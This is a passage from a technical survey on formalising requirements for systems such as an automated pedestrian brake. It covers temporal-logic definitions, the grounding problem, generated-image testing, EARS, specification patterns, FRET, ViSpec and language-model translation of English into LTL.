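| The detector first finds the pedestrian at 12 m, the command follows 0.1 s later, and the car hits them | Satisfied | Violated |
| The detector never finds the pedestrian and the car hits them at full speed | Satisfied | Violated |
| The detector reports a ghost and the car drives on | Violated | Satisfied |

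With the first definition, the requirement holds vacuously whenever the detector misses a pedestrian, because *near* never becomes true in the log even though someone was standing in front of the car. A detector that never reports anybody would pass every test, and a manufacturer could reduce recorded violations by making the detector less sensitive.

So *near* has to refer to the street, and the detector's reports need a separate proposition, *detected*. If the controller takes up to 0.1 seconds to react, the detector has the other 1.0:

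$$G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow F_{[0,1.0]}\ \text{detected}), \qquad G\,(\text{detected} \rightarrow F_{[0,0.1]}\ \text{brake}).$$

The left formula is an assumption that the controller's programmers rely on, and the right formula is their machine specification. If both are true, the braking requirement follows, because the two delays add up to at most 1.1 seconds. After a collision, investigators can check which formula was false.

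Detectors report a confidence with each pedestrian, so whether a pedestrian in the log counts as *detected* depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. In the simulated braking system that Bennaceur and colleagues tested, the detector's confidence was consistently too low to trigger braking when the pedestrian was a child. One of their repairs made the system brake gently at confidences from 30% to 85% and fully above that. Before the repair, the car hit the child in every run, and afterwards it did so in 2 runs out of 25. The repair also split *brake* into two propositions, because a requirement that mentions "the brake command" now has to specify gentle or full braking.

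To evaluate *near*, testers need a record of the street that doesn't depend on the detector, such as the positions stored in a simulator. If Bennaceur and colleagues had defined *near* by the detector's reports, the runs with undetected children would have counted as successes. On a public road, engineers can ask people to label the video afterwards, though the labels will contain mistakes. A glossary entry should therefore state what the proposition means and how testers will determine whether it is true.

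### When definitions run out

People can usually tell whether a video shows a pedestrian, but nobody has an exact definition that a program could apply to the pixels. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) studied this difficulty in connection with ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronic systems. The edition they assessed assumes engineers have a complete specification of each component's safety requirements, so they can check every design step against the one before.

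Salay and Czarnecki try out a definition for a pedestrian detector. An object in image $I$ is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected:

$$\exists\, l, l', a, a', t, h \in I:\ \text{Leg}(l) \wedge \text{Leg}(l') \wedge \text{Arm}(a) \wedge \text{Arm}(a') \wedge \text{Torso}(t) \wedge \text{Head}(h) \wedge \text{Connected}(l, l', a, a', t, h),$$

with $l \neq l'$ and $a \neq a'$. The formula is precise, but nobody can evaluate it on an actual image without definitions of a leg, an arm, a torso and a head, and these are as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Further definitions would only put it off, because at some point a word has to connect to the numbers in the image.

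Even with perfect definitions of the body parts, the formula would be only a sufficient condition. It leaves out a person who has lost an arm or whose head is hidden behind a sign. Salay and Czarnecki also give a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall. This is easier to measure, but other objects, such as most dustbins, also meet it.

Experts can sometimes make a requirement precise by changing one word. Salay and Czarnecki compare "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with "detect obstacles within 10 meters". Radar and laser sensors can measure whether something solid is in the way, so engineers can specify the second requirement precisely and program it without machine learning. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, a car that brakes for all obstacles also brakes for all pedestrians. It may also brake for an empty cardboard box, and people who know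 drivers would have to judge whether drivers would accept that. The substitution fails if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to detect which one is a person.

Salay and Czarnecki also suggest a notation closer to the image, using models that represent a body as a set of connected parts, like a wire figure. Engineers still train such a model partly on examples, but a person can look at the figure and see roughly what it covers, which is much harder to do with a neural network's millions of numbers.

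Without a specification, many verification and testing methods can't be used. Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the methods recommended by ISO 26262 would remain usable, giving more weight to those it recommends more strongly. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remained, even for a component whose inner workings people can understand. For a component that people can't understand but that has a specification, 97% of the testing methods remained, but only 26% of the verification methods. Even a partial specification of a neural network is therefore worth some effort, mainly for the testing it makes possible.

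### Letting examples define the words

Matthew Dwyer's proposal to test networks on generated images relies on labelled examples instead of definitions. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full. Each requirement has a precondition, which describes an image, and a postcondition, which limits what the network may do in response. In one example, if a vehicle is within 10 m, in front and in the same lane, the network must not accelerate. Those three conditions are glossary terms, and each serves as an atomic proposition about a single image. The postcondition is easy to formalise because acceleration is one of the network's outputs, but the precondition is difficult.

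The method first uses software to label each of the network's training images with the glossary terms that apply to it. For simulated driving scenes, the software uses a graph of the objects and their relations. If the graph shows the test car in lane 1, another car in lane 2, and lane 2 to the left of lane 1, the software records a car in the lane to the left. For photographs, which have no such graph, a second model answers a yes-or-no question for each term, such as whether the animal has feathers.

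The researchers then fine-tune an existing image generator on the images that meet the precondition. They train a separate generator for each precondition, and for the driving scenes each one took about 80 minutes to train on one graphics processor. They feed the generated images to the network and count a failure whenever its output violates the postcondition.

The problem with the braking requirement doesn't arise here, because the network under test doesn't affect which images meet the precondition. Domain experts can also contribute without writing any logic, by choosing the terms and correcting the labels. Almost anyone could do this for pedestrians, but it would take a radiologist to do it for tumours in a scan.

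Some generated images don't meet the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues trained separate classifiers to count them, and these classified 91.9% of the images as matching across 19 requirements. For the seven driving requirements, the average was 82.3% and the lowest was 65%. The classifiers also make mistakes. When the researchers looked at rejected images for the lowest-scoring requirement, most seemed to match. Still, a pass on an image that doesn't match is not evidence that the requirement holds.

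Distances caused the clearest failure. One requirement said that the car should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 m in front of it. The researchers examined 30 images on which the network had failed this test. All of them showed a vehicle within 10 m, so the network had been right not to accelerate. They suspect that the generator had not learned the distance precisely, since even people find it hard to tell 9.5 m from 10.5 m in a picture. After they removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 m ahead, false alarms fell from 11.3% of all tests to 0.1%. The phrase "a pedestrian within 30 m" may well cause the same problem, because it depends on the same kind of judgement at a greater distance.

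Labels can also be wrong. In a set of hand-labelled portraits, the researchers checked ten that were labelled as showing someone with glasses and wavy hair but that their classifiers had rejected. One person had no glasses and four did not have wavy hair.

There is also no guarantee that the generated images cover every situation the precondition describes. Mozumder and colleagues found that their variety closely follows that of the images used to train the generator, and they leave evidence of coverage to future work. If the training images include no one in a wheelchair, the generated ones probably won't either, and a network that has never encountered wheelchairs may pass every test. The method also checks one image at a time, so it could test whether a detector finds a pedestrian in a frame, but not whether it misses the pedestrian in 12 frames in a row.

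Some failures exposed a badly written requirement. The network often broke the rule that it must slow down when a red or yellow light controls its lane. In the failing images, the light was red but far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding "within 25 meters" to the precondition. A driving instructor would know that distance matters but might not think to mention it.

Another unstated assumption is that the car is travelling faster than 18 km/h. The requirement not to accelerate within 10 m of the vehicle in front comes from Virginia's law on following too closely, which the researchers interpret using the rule that drivers should stay at least two seconds behind. They chose 10 m to be shorter than any distance the two-second rule requires, so that every violation of their requirement would also break the law. But at 18 km/h or less, a car travels no more than 10 m in two seconds,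 so a car in a slow queue can legally accelerate when it is 9 m behind the next one. A single image doesn't show whether the car is travelling fast enough for the requirement to match the law.

### Who should describe the world

A domain model is a description of the environment that combines the terms with the assumptions. Large language models can produce one in seconds, and at the September 2025 seminar on specification engineering, Pamela Zave, Alcino Cunha and Eunsuk Kang discussed who should use them for this. Chechik and colleagues report that the group called it a "bad idea" to encourage non-experts to model a domain with a language model, because non-experts cannot properly judge the output. If the output gives a car's deceleration on a wet road as 7 m/s², a brake engineer will object, but most other people will not notice anything wrong.

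The group thought that having domain experts work with a language model was a "good idea". The model can draft the description in English or in a formal language and answer questions that help to validate it. It can also help experts get started, encourage them to continue and stimulate their thinking. The group gave the example of checking assumptions in a safety-critical system, where a model can point out edge cases and failures that experts might overlook. For the brake, these might include a person lying in the road or one half hidden by an umbrella. Experts can dismiss a silly suggestion in seconds, so the model can be useful even if it is often wrong.

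These are the opinions of three experienced researchers, who did not test them in an experiment. The closest evidence from the seminar is a preliminary study presented by Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed. He gave people and groups of AI agents the same task, designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote documents with correct syntax, but they committed to details too early, let errors of meaning spread from one document to the next, and showed what he called "ontology drift", a shift in their concepts. The human designers kept reformulating the problem until its meaning was stable, and only then formalised it. The study supports the group's warning about unsupervised output, but it doesn't show that an expert with a language model writes a better domain model than an expert without one.

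### The case for ignorance

In *Formal Methods*, an essay that seems to point the other way, Daniel Berry suggests that formal methods help most when the person applying them knows least about the domain. Berry, a requirements engineering researcher, wrote the essay around 2001 and presents it as personal opinion. His main example is a start-up that hired him to help write the requirements for a network switch, though he protested that he knew nothing about networks. By his own account, he did better work there than he usually does in fields he knows.

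Berry explains that the engineers all used the same words in slightly different ways, and none of them knew the others' unstated assumptions. Because he had no assumptions of his own, he had to ask what each word meant, and he treated every small difference in the answers as an inconsistency to resolve. He concludes that a requirements team needs at least one domain expert and at least one "smart ignoramus", someone who understands how software systems are built, notices contradictions and isn't afraid to ask questions that sound stupid.

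For example, the braking requirement is that the car must brake when a pedestrian is within 30 m. An outsider might ask whether that includes people on the pavement. As written it does, so the car would hardly ever move on a busy shopping street. The brake engineers meant people in the car's path, which seemed too obvious to write down.

The outsider might then ask which part of the car the 30 m is measured from. For years, the camera engineer may have measured from the camera and the brake engineer from the front bumper, 2 m further forward, each correctly for their own work. The 1.1-second deadline leaves less than a metre to spare on a dry road, so if the detector measures from the camera, a car that just meets the deadline will hit the pedestrian at about 14 km/h.

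Berry's evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from one project whose success he judged himself. He also quotes a letter in which Martin Feather suggests another explanation, that formal methods attract people who are good at abstraction and would improve almost any project. Another of his stories fits his thesis less well than he thinks. David Robertson worked with mathematicians who knew temporal logic thoroughly but couldn't specify a simple system with it until he wrote them a prototype of less than 100 lines. Their inexperience in applying the logic did not help them, and Robertson's own explanation was that they lacked training in representing problems.

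Formalizing a requirement doesn't correct a misunderstanding of the domain either. Berry reports Oded Sudarsky's observation that the misunderstanding ends up in the formal specification, where clients find it harder to spot. Berry also notes that formal methods are good at exposing wrong statements but poor at exposing missing ones. The missing words "in the car's path" are hard to catch this way because the formula is consistent without them.

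### Dividing the work

Berry and the seminar group disagree less than they appear to. Berry wants outsiders to ask questions and experts to answer them, while the group objects only to outsiders judging answers that no expert has seen. An outsider who asks a brake engineer about wet roads is following Berry's advice. If the outsider asks a language model instead and copies down the reply, the questions may be just as good, but nobody in the conversation can tell whether a deceleration of 7 m/s² is wrong.

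The group approves of an expert working alone with a language model, but this still conflicts with Berry's view because there is no outsider. An expert who would never think to write "in the car's path" may also not notice that it is missing from a draft. The language model might point out the omission, since the group wants to use it partly to suggest edge cases. But it was trained on a lot of text about cars, so it isn't ignorant in Berry's sense, and it may fill the gap with the usual convention without saying so. Nobody at the seminar reported comparing a language model with a human outsider in this role.

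To meet both concerns, the outsider could ask the questions and write down the answers, while the experts decide what goes into the glossary and the list of assumptions. A language model may suggest questions to either side, but no entry should be based on the model's output alone. If two experts use a term differently, they can agree on one meaning or introduce two terms.

The outsider doesn't have to be a formal-methods specialist and could be an engineer from another department, much as companies choose code inspectors from outside the development team. A specialist can join later to check that the assumptions and the machine specification together imply the requirement. Berry notes that engineers' areas of ignorance shrink with time, so an outsider becomes less useful as they learn the domain.

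For the brake, the result might look like this, with invented answers:

| Entry | The outsider's question | The experts' answer | How testers observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *near* | Do people on the pavement count, and where does the 30 m start? | A person in the car's path, on foot or in a wheelchair, within 30 m of the front bumper | Positions stored in the simulator, or a dummy at a measured spot on a test track |
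| *detected* | How sure does the detector have to be? | It reports the person with a confidence of at least 85% | Detector log |
| *brake* | Is this the signal or the force on the wheels? | The signal for full braking | Controller log |
| Assumption: grip | What happens in the rain? | The car slows at 7 m/s² or more, so the guarantee covers dry roads only | Measured deceleration |
| Assumption: visibility | What if a van or fog hides the person? | The person is in plain view from 30 m onwards, and fog is no thicker than an agreed limit | Scene settings in the simulator, or a visibility meter on the track |

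The last two rows narrow what the manufacturer can promise. Bennaceur and colleagues similarly assumed in their model that the pedestrian is visible, but this assumption failed in simulated fog at a setting of 50%. They counted these runs as genuine failures because drivers can expect such fog on real roads. A manufacturer that excludes fog from its guarantee still has to decide what the car should do if fog develops during a journey.

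## Writing requirements in restricted English, patterns and diagrams

Once the glossary defines *near* and *brake*, someone has to combine them into a requirement. In several methods that don't use machine learning, the writer uses a restricted form of sentence or diagram, and a fixed rule translates it into logic. Specialists can then check the rule once instead of checking every translation.

### Sentences in a fixed order

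The lightest restriction is the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which Alistair Mavin and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce published in 2009. While analysing airworthiness regulations for a jet engine's control system, Mavin noticed that the well-written requirements shared a structure. EARS requires that structure: any preconditions, then at most one trigger, the name of the system, "shall", and the response. Keywords mark the clauses and distinguish five basic types of sentence.

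| Type | Keyword | Example for the brake |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | none | The brake controller shall log every brake command. |
| Event-driven | When | When a pedestrian comes within 30 m, the brake controller shall issue the brake command within 1.1 seconds. |
| State-driven | While | While the car is parked, the brake controller shall keep the brake command off. |
| Optional feature | Where | Where the car has a rain sensor, the brake controller shall reduce the top speed in rain. |
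| Unwanted behaviour | If, then | If the camera fails, then the brake controller shall warn the driver. |

Writers can combine the types, as in "While the car is moving forwards, when a pedestrian comes within 30 m, ...". Writers need little training and no special software to use EARS, and companies such as Airbus, Bosch and Siemens have adopted it. Sentences with more than three preconditions become hard to read.

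EARS reduces ambiguity, but an EARS sentence is not yet a logical formula. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, call its sentence types "informal templates". A writer can put any English between the keywords. "The brake controller shall issue the brake command promptly" is valid EARS, but no program can compute a deadline from "promptly". Even the event-driven sentence in the table leaves open whether the controller must respond once, when the pedestrian arrives, or repeatedly for as long as someone is near.

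### A catalogue of formulas

In the late 1990s, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of property specification patterns, which are ready-made logical formulas for common requirements. The writer chooses a pattern and fills in the propositions. In the table, W is the "weak until", which works like U except that the awaited event may never occur.

| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Example |
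|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | $p$ never happens | $G\,\neg p$ | The brake command never comes on in a parked car |
| Existence | $p$ happens at least once | $F\,p$ | The brake tests itself at some point |
| Response | Every $p$ leads to an $s$ | $G\,(p \rightarrow F\,s)$ | Whenever a pedestrian is near, the brake command follows |
| Precedence | $p$ does not happen until $s$ has | $\neg p\ W\ s$ | The car does not move off until the self-test has passed |

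The writer also chooses a scope, which is the part of the run where the pattern must hold. It can be the whole run, the part before some event, the part after one, or a stretch between two events. Scopes are where handwritten formulas tend to go wrong. Suppose the brake must not be released ($p$) between the start of braking ($q$) and the moment the car stops ($r$). The catalogue offers two formulas for this:

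$$G\,\big((q \wedge \neg r \wedge F\,r) \rightarrow (\neg p\ U\ r)\big), \qquad G\,\big((q \wedge \neg r) \rightarrow (\neg p\ W\ r)\big).$$

The left formula applies only if the car eventually stops. If the car releases the brake, drives on, and is still moving when the recording ends, the recording satisfies the left formula but violates the right one. A brake engineer would want the right one, but few could pick it out from the symbols. The catalogue distinguishes them in words, as "between $q$ and $r$" and "after $q$ until $r$".

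To see whether the patterns covered what people write in practice, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources. About 92% matched a pattern, and response was the most common. This is good evidence that a short catalogue can cover most of the specifications people write. However, the sample contains only properties that somebody had already formalised or was preparing to formalise, so it is weaker evidence about what a clinician or a driver would ask for. The original response pattern also has no deadline, so a brake command issued an hour late would satisfy it. Later researchers added patterns for real time, and the braking requirement is a response with a time limit.

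### How FRET builds a formula

The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), an open-source program from NASA's Ames Research Center, lets people type a requirement as a sentence in a restricted English called FRETish. A sentence has up to seven fields, in a fixed order. The braking requirement, for a controller that works in steps of a tenth of a second, becomes

`whenever near BrakeController shall within 11 ticks satisfy brake`

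| Field | In this sentence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | left out | Limits the requirement to a mode of operation, or to the time before or after one |
| Condition | `whenever near` | States what calls for the response |
| Component | `BrakeController` | Names the part that must comply (compulsory) |
| Shall | `shall` | Marks the sentence as a requirement (compulsory) |
| Probability | left out | Sets how likely a timely response must be |
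| Timing | `within 11 ticks` | States when the response is due |
| Response | `satisfy brake` | States what must be true (compulsory) |

Before the 2025 extension, FRET had eight options for scope, two for the condition and ten for timing, which makes 160 combinations. Each combination has its own formula with gaps for the names. Mavridou and colleagues brought the total to 560, and nobody writes these formulas by hand. Their algorithm starts with the timing, where `within 11 ticks` gives $F_{[0,11]}$ followed by the response. It adds the probability if there is one, then the condition, where `whenever` gives "always, if the condition holds, then ...". Finally it restricts the result to the scope. FRET stores the finished formulas, recognises the combination as the user types, and inserts the names within milliseconds. For the brake the result is

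$$G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow F_{[0,11]}\ \text{brake}),$$

which is the formula from the start, with time counted in tenths of a second.

If the writer begins with `upon` instead of `whenever`, the formula changes to

$$G\,\big((\neg\text{near} \wedge X\,\text{near}) \rightarrow X\,F_{[0,11]}\ \text{brake}\big)\ \wedge\ (\text{near} \rightarrow F_{[0,11]}\ \text{brake}),$$

where X means "at the next moment". Now only the change from "nobody near" to "somebody near" calls for a response. The last part covers a run that starts with someone already near.

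| What happens | `whenever near` | `upon near` |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian stays near for 5 s, and the command comes on after 0.5 s for a single step | Violated | Satisfied |
| A second pedestrian steps out while the first is still near, and the command, given once for the first, does not come on again | Violated | Satisfied |
| A pedestrian stays near for 5 s, and the command comes on for a single step once a second | Satisfied | Satisfied |
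| The command first comes on after 1.3 s | Violated | Violated |

In ordinary English, many people would use "whenever" and "upon" interchangeably. FRET also treats `when`, `if` and `where` as synonyms of `upon`, so anyone moving from EARS to FRETish has to be careful. "Where the car has a rain sensor" describes a type of car in EARS, but in FRETish it would describe an event.

The third row is the flickering brake again, which neither keyword fixes. The engineers need another sentence, such as `upon brake BrakeController shall until stopped satisfy brake`, which keeps the command on until the car stops. This would also stop the car for every false detection, even one that lasts a tenth of a second. Replacing `stopped` with `clear` avoids this but risks releasing the brake when the detector stops detecting a real pedestrian. FRET produces a correct formula for either sentence, so the engineers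 have to choose between them.

Leaving out the timing is riskier still, because FRET then assumes "eventually". In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) describe four projects in which they formalised 211 requirements, 66 of which either used "eventually" or had no timing. One requirement with no timing is that an aircraft engine controller shall meet its control objectives when sensors are faulty. The resulting formula holds however late the controller meets them, but an English reader would probably take the sentence to mean "at once" or "throughout".

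### Showing the writer what the sentence means

FRET offers some protection against such surprises. It describes the exact meaning of each sentence in words and in a diagram, and it lets the writer simulate the formula (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*). The diagram is a timeline that shows when the requirement applies and when the response is due. In the simulator, the writer sets when each proposition is true and sees whether the formula holds. Somebody who wrote `upon near` could add a second pedestrian and see that the requirement lets the car ignore the second one.

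These aids help only a writer who thinks of the second pedestrian. They also explain only the FRETish sentence, not the original requirement, which FRET keeps as a comment. In one entry that Mavridou and colleagues list, the English requires a runway intrusion to be detected "with probability greater than 0.99%", which is less than one time in a hundred, while the FRETish sentence uses 0.9999. The English is presumably a slip for 99.99%, but FRET can't detect the mismatch because it doesn't process the comment.

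The rule that produces the formulas can also be wrong. Mavridou and colleagues tested all 560 combinations on small random models. For each model, one program worked out whether the requirement should hold, and a model checker (a program that tests formulas against models) evaluated the formula. The tests showed that the formulas for requirements limited to a mode wrongly imposed nothing if the mode never ended, the same confusion as between the two brake-release formulas above. The researchers had missed this mistake even though they know temporal logic well. An error in a fixed rule affects every requirement that uses it, but correcting the rule once corrects them all.

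### Probabilities and learned components

The probability field is new, and it makes FRETish usable for components that will sometimes fail. If the pedestrian detector has one second to find someone, the requirement might be

`whenever near Detector shall with probability >= 0.99 within 10 ticks satisfy detected`

and the formula is

$$P_{\ge 1}\big[\,G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow P_{\ge 0.99}[\,F_{[0,10]}\ \text{detected}\,])\,\big].$$

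A formula like this is about all the ways a run might continue and how likely each is, whereas an LTL formula is about a single trace. This one requires that whenever someone is near, the chance of detecting them within a second is at least 99%.

Mavridou and colleagues considered putting the probability at the start of the sentence, where it would cover the whole requirement, but rejected this because the requirement could then be satisfied vacuously. Suppose a pedestrian appears on only one drive in 200. A detector that never finds anybody would still meet "with probability at least 0.99, everyone near is detected within a second", because 99.5% of drives have nobody to detect. If the probability comes just before the timing instead, the 99% applies only when someone is there.

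Whether the formula is true also depends on the model of the street. For the detector that never finds 1% of pedestrians, the formula is false if the model treats those people as a separate group, and true if the model gives everyone the same independent 10% miss rate. The sentence is the same in both cases, so whoever approves it also needs to know how the model describes people.

The researchers tried the extended language on 391 requirements and could express 334 of them, or 85%. Most of the rest needed a time window that doesn't start at zero, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units", or an "until" with a deadline. Without probabilities, a writer can often avoid the missing "until" by splitting the requirement. For example, "The car halts within 3 seconds, with the brake on until it does" can become one sentence about halting and another about the brake. Splitting doesn't work with probabilities,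 because two events that each have a 99% chance may have only a 98% chance of happening together.

The 334 requirements include 21 from the research centre of RTX, an aerospace company, for a perception system that helps an aircraft taxi, take off and land. The system combines ordinary sensors with learned ones, and a detector flags images unlike those in the training data. FRETish could express all 21 requirements, after roughly 30 hours of discussion over several months. The company's representative called the tool accessible to "typical engineers without much formal methods background" and the learning period short, but warned that conditions and modes require more than a beginner's intuition. This assessment is encouraging, but it came from an expert in formal logic rather than from the engineers themselves.

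### Drawing a requirement

Some people may find a picture easier than a sentence. In ViSpec (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015), the user assembles a requirement on a timeline, and the tool produces a formula in metric temporal logic, a real-time logic closely related to STL.

The building block is a rectangle called a template. The user picks an operator, such as "Always" or "At Least Once", sets its time limits, and says whether a signal should be above or below a threshold. The tool then displays several curves that meet these conditions, and the user selects one. The curve's exact shape doesn't matter, since any curve on the correct side of the threshold satisfies the same formula.

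The connections between templates supply the rest of the logic. A template placed below another means "if the first is true, then the second". A box around two templates means "and". A template nested inside another starts its clock at each moment when the outer condition holds. The software stores the drawing as a tree and works through it from the top, writing an operator, a condition and a connective at each branch. For a one-minute drive, the brake needs an "Always" template for a distance below 30 m, with an "At Least Once" template for the brake command nested inside:

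$$G_{[0,60]}\,\big(\text{distance} < 30 \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ (\text{brake} > 0.5)\big).$$

If the user puts the braking template below the distance template without nesting it, the formula becomes

$$G_{[0,60]}\,(\text{distance} < 30) \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ (\text{brake} > 0.5).$$

This requires braking only if a pedestrian stays within 30 m for the entire minute, so it holds vacuously on almost every drive. The two drawings differ by an indentation and a connecting mark.

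Hoxha and colleagues tested the tool with 20 students who had no experience of working with requirements and 10 people from industry who had such experience, though not necessarily in logic. After a 90-second tutorial, everyone had up to 45 minutes to turn ten English sentences about cars into formulas. Specialists graded the formulas from 1 to 5, where 5 meant completely accurate, 4 meant that debugging software could repair the error, and 3 meant that a specialist could easily repair it.

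The students averaged 4.43 and the people from industry 4.76. Those are high grades after 90 seconds of teaching, but any grade below 5 means the formula was wrong. The students' average means that at least about one in seven of their formulas was wrong, and more if some wrong formulas got above the lowest grade. Hoxha and colleagues counted an average above 3 as success, which is reasonable if a specialist will review the result but much less so otherwise.

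The hardest task was to say that the car's speed should go over 80 at some point in the first 40 seconds, and that engine speed should then stay over 4,000 for 30 seconds. An earlier task was almost the same but began with "if", so a car that never reaches 80 satisfies the earlier requirement but violates the later one. The later task was the only one on which the industry group did significantly better than the students, and the researchers decided that the tutorial should cover the difference between "if" and "and" in more detail. They also found no link between time spent and accuracy, which they think may mean that people were unaware of their mistakes.

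The study had no comparison group. Hoxha and colleagues assumed from informal experience that untrained people can't write the logic directly, and left a test with industry users for later. The tasks also matched the kinds of formula that ViSpec offers, and the participants started from finished sentences. An expert who must first decide what to require has a harder job, which the researchers proposed to study next.

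### What the forms leave out

No restricted form covers every requirement. FRETish cannot express "for every sensor", so Farrell and colleagues had to imitate it with a naming convention in the engine project. What must hold in a mode is natural to write in FRETish, but a change of mode is awkward to express. For a lung ventilator, Farrell and colleagues formalised 121 of the 142 requirements they considered, and some of the others did not fit the language.

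The surveys of published requirements may understate this problem. About 70% of the 334 requirements that Mavridou and colleagues expressed used just five of the 560 combinations, which seems to confirm Dwyer's finding that a few forms are enough. But none of the five uses the scope field, and only 4% of the 334 requirements do. In the RTX case, a third of the requirements use it, as do 72 of the 121 in the ventilator project. People who build machines think in modes, so a catalogue based on the research literature could leave out the scoped forms they need most.

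A requirement can also lose part of its meaning when it is rewritten to fit the form. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) reports translating into FRETish 146 safety requirements for a robot that helps people dress. One required the robot to listen for speech while it is talking, and another required it to stop talking when the user speaks. Both became the same sentence, which says that the robot's audio stops once it detects speech. A robot that never listens satisfies that sentence, because it never detects speech. Other merges were useful because they showed that requirements derived from different hazards demanded the same behaviour. The 146 requirements became 117 distinct sentences.

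The form did force people to be specific. "In a timely manner" became 30 seconds in one requirement and 5 ticks in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of 0.9. The numbers came from an expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. They are easier to challenge than the original wording, since a reader might well ask whether a robot that fails to detect one potential collision in ten is good enough.

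FRET can also check whether any system could meet a whole set of sentences at once. In the dressing project, the check found a conflict between one sentence that required the robot to confirm an ambiguous command immediately and others that required it to use another means of communication first. The check ignores probabilities, and it ran out of time on some groups of sentences.

The domain expert in this project spent only about 10 hours in discussions over 10 weeks, or roughly four minutes per requirement. However, two researchers wrote the sentences, and the expert reviewed them along with a FRET specialist. The project therefore shows that a domain expert can help correct FRETish, but it does not show that an expert can write it alone.

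Most of the other evidence on FRET is opinion. According to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), the industrial partner in the engine project found the tool "very easy to use" and the FRETish requirements "much more clear" than the English ones. In *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021), the researchers on that project reported no steep learning curve for either side. These opinions don't measure how often a newcomer writes `upon` where `whenever` was needed.

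Shahar Maoz, a software engineering researcher, made the same complaint about the whole field at the September 2025 seminar on specification engineering. Chechik and colleagues report him saying that people know LTL is hard to read and write, and that researchers offered patterns as a remedy but have done "very little research" on whether patterns are easy to learn or effective in use. This gap is striking because the idea is more than 25 years old. A working group at the seminar asked for standard tasks for comparing notations, and noted that domain experts, programmers and specialists have different needs.

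Part of the difficulty may come from Boolean formulas, which are built from "and", "or" and "not". In an experiment with 181 participants, Maoz and Ilia Shevrin tested what makes these formulas hard to understand. Removing negations and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that helped most. FRETish hides the temporal operators, but its conditions and responses are still Boolean formulas, so a domain expert who has learned every keyword can still struggle to understand `!(near & !clear)`. The participants were software engineers, who read such expressions regularly at work, and nobody has yet run the same test on domain experts such as anaesthetists or brake engineers.

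## Translating free text into logic with language models

An expert who doesn't want to learn a restricted form can write the requirement in ordinary English and have a large language model turn it into a formula. In the simplest version, the model is given the sentence and two or three worked examples, and asked for LTL or STL. In one-pass translation, the system returns a formula without asking the expert any questions. Unlike FRET, a language model doesn't translate by a fixed rule that specialists could check once, so each formula must be checked separately.

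Researchers have added programs that prevent or catch some of the language model's mistakes. These programs are good at ensuring that the output is a well-formed formula, but much worse at ensuring that it correctly translates the text.

### From a sentence to a formula

Two recent systems contain most of the steps. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, used small models that a company can run on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send confidential requirements to an outside service. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, further trained an existing model with three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Both teams switched off parts of their systems and measured the effect. They counted a formula as correct if it was equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both.

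The system first has to find the propositions, such as *near* and *brake*. If experts have already written a glossary, the system can give it to the model along with the sentence, as NeuroNL2LTL does. With the definitions, 27.8% of NeuroNL2LTL's formulas were correct, compared with 19.3% without them.

A model without a glossary invents its own propositions, often badly. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six general-purpose models. Some packed several conditions into one proposition, or defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" separately instead of negating one. A verifier will then consider traces in which both are true. A glossary prevents such inventions, but the model can still choose the wrong proposition, such as *detected* where the sentence means *near*.

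LTLGuard then looks for similar sentences among 137 that people have already translated into formulas. It replaces the propositions in these examples with placeholders, so an example about requests can also help translate a sentence about pedestrians. A second model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the system adds the examples whose numbers are closest to the new sentence's to the translating model's prompt. This step helped most, raising the share of correct formulas from 50% to 76% with Qwen2.5, the largest of the four models at 14 billion parameters, and from 16% to 60% with Phi-3, the smallest.

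The interpretations in the stored examples also carry over to new translations. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could mean that both a and b are false or that at least one of them is. LTLGuard translated it as "at least one" when its store contained a near-identical sentence whose formula had that meaning, and as "both" when it didn't. When the researchers changed the stored formula, the output changed to match. A company could use this to enforce its own conventions, but a mistake in a stored example would spread to similar requirements.

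The next step restricts what the model can write. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a symbol, a word or part of a word. A program that knows the grammar of LTL can block every token that would make the formula malformed. After `G (near ->`, for instance, the model can continue with `F` or `brake` but not with a closing bracket. Describing the grammar in the prompt without blocking tokens lowered Qwen's share of correct formulas from 68.5% to 34.2%.

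NeuroNL2LTL applies its grammar to an intermediate language. The model writes "always, if near, then eventually brake", and fixed rules convert this into $G(\text{near} \rightarrow F\ \text{brake})$. When the model wrote LTL directly, only 16.7% of its formulas were correct.

Grammar constraints remove only malformed formulas. They matter mainly for small models, since Newcomb and Ochoa found syntax errors in just two of the 450 formulas their models produced.

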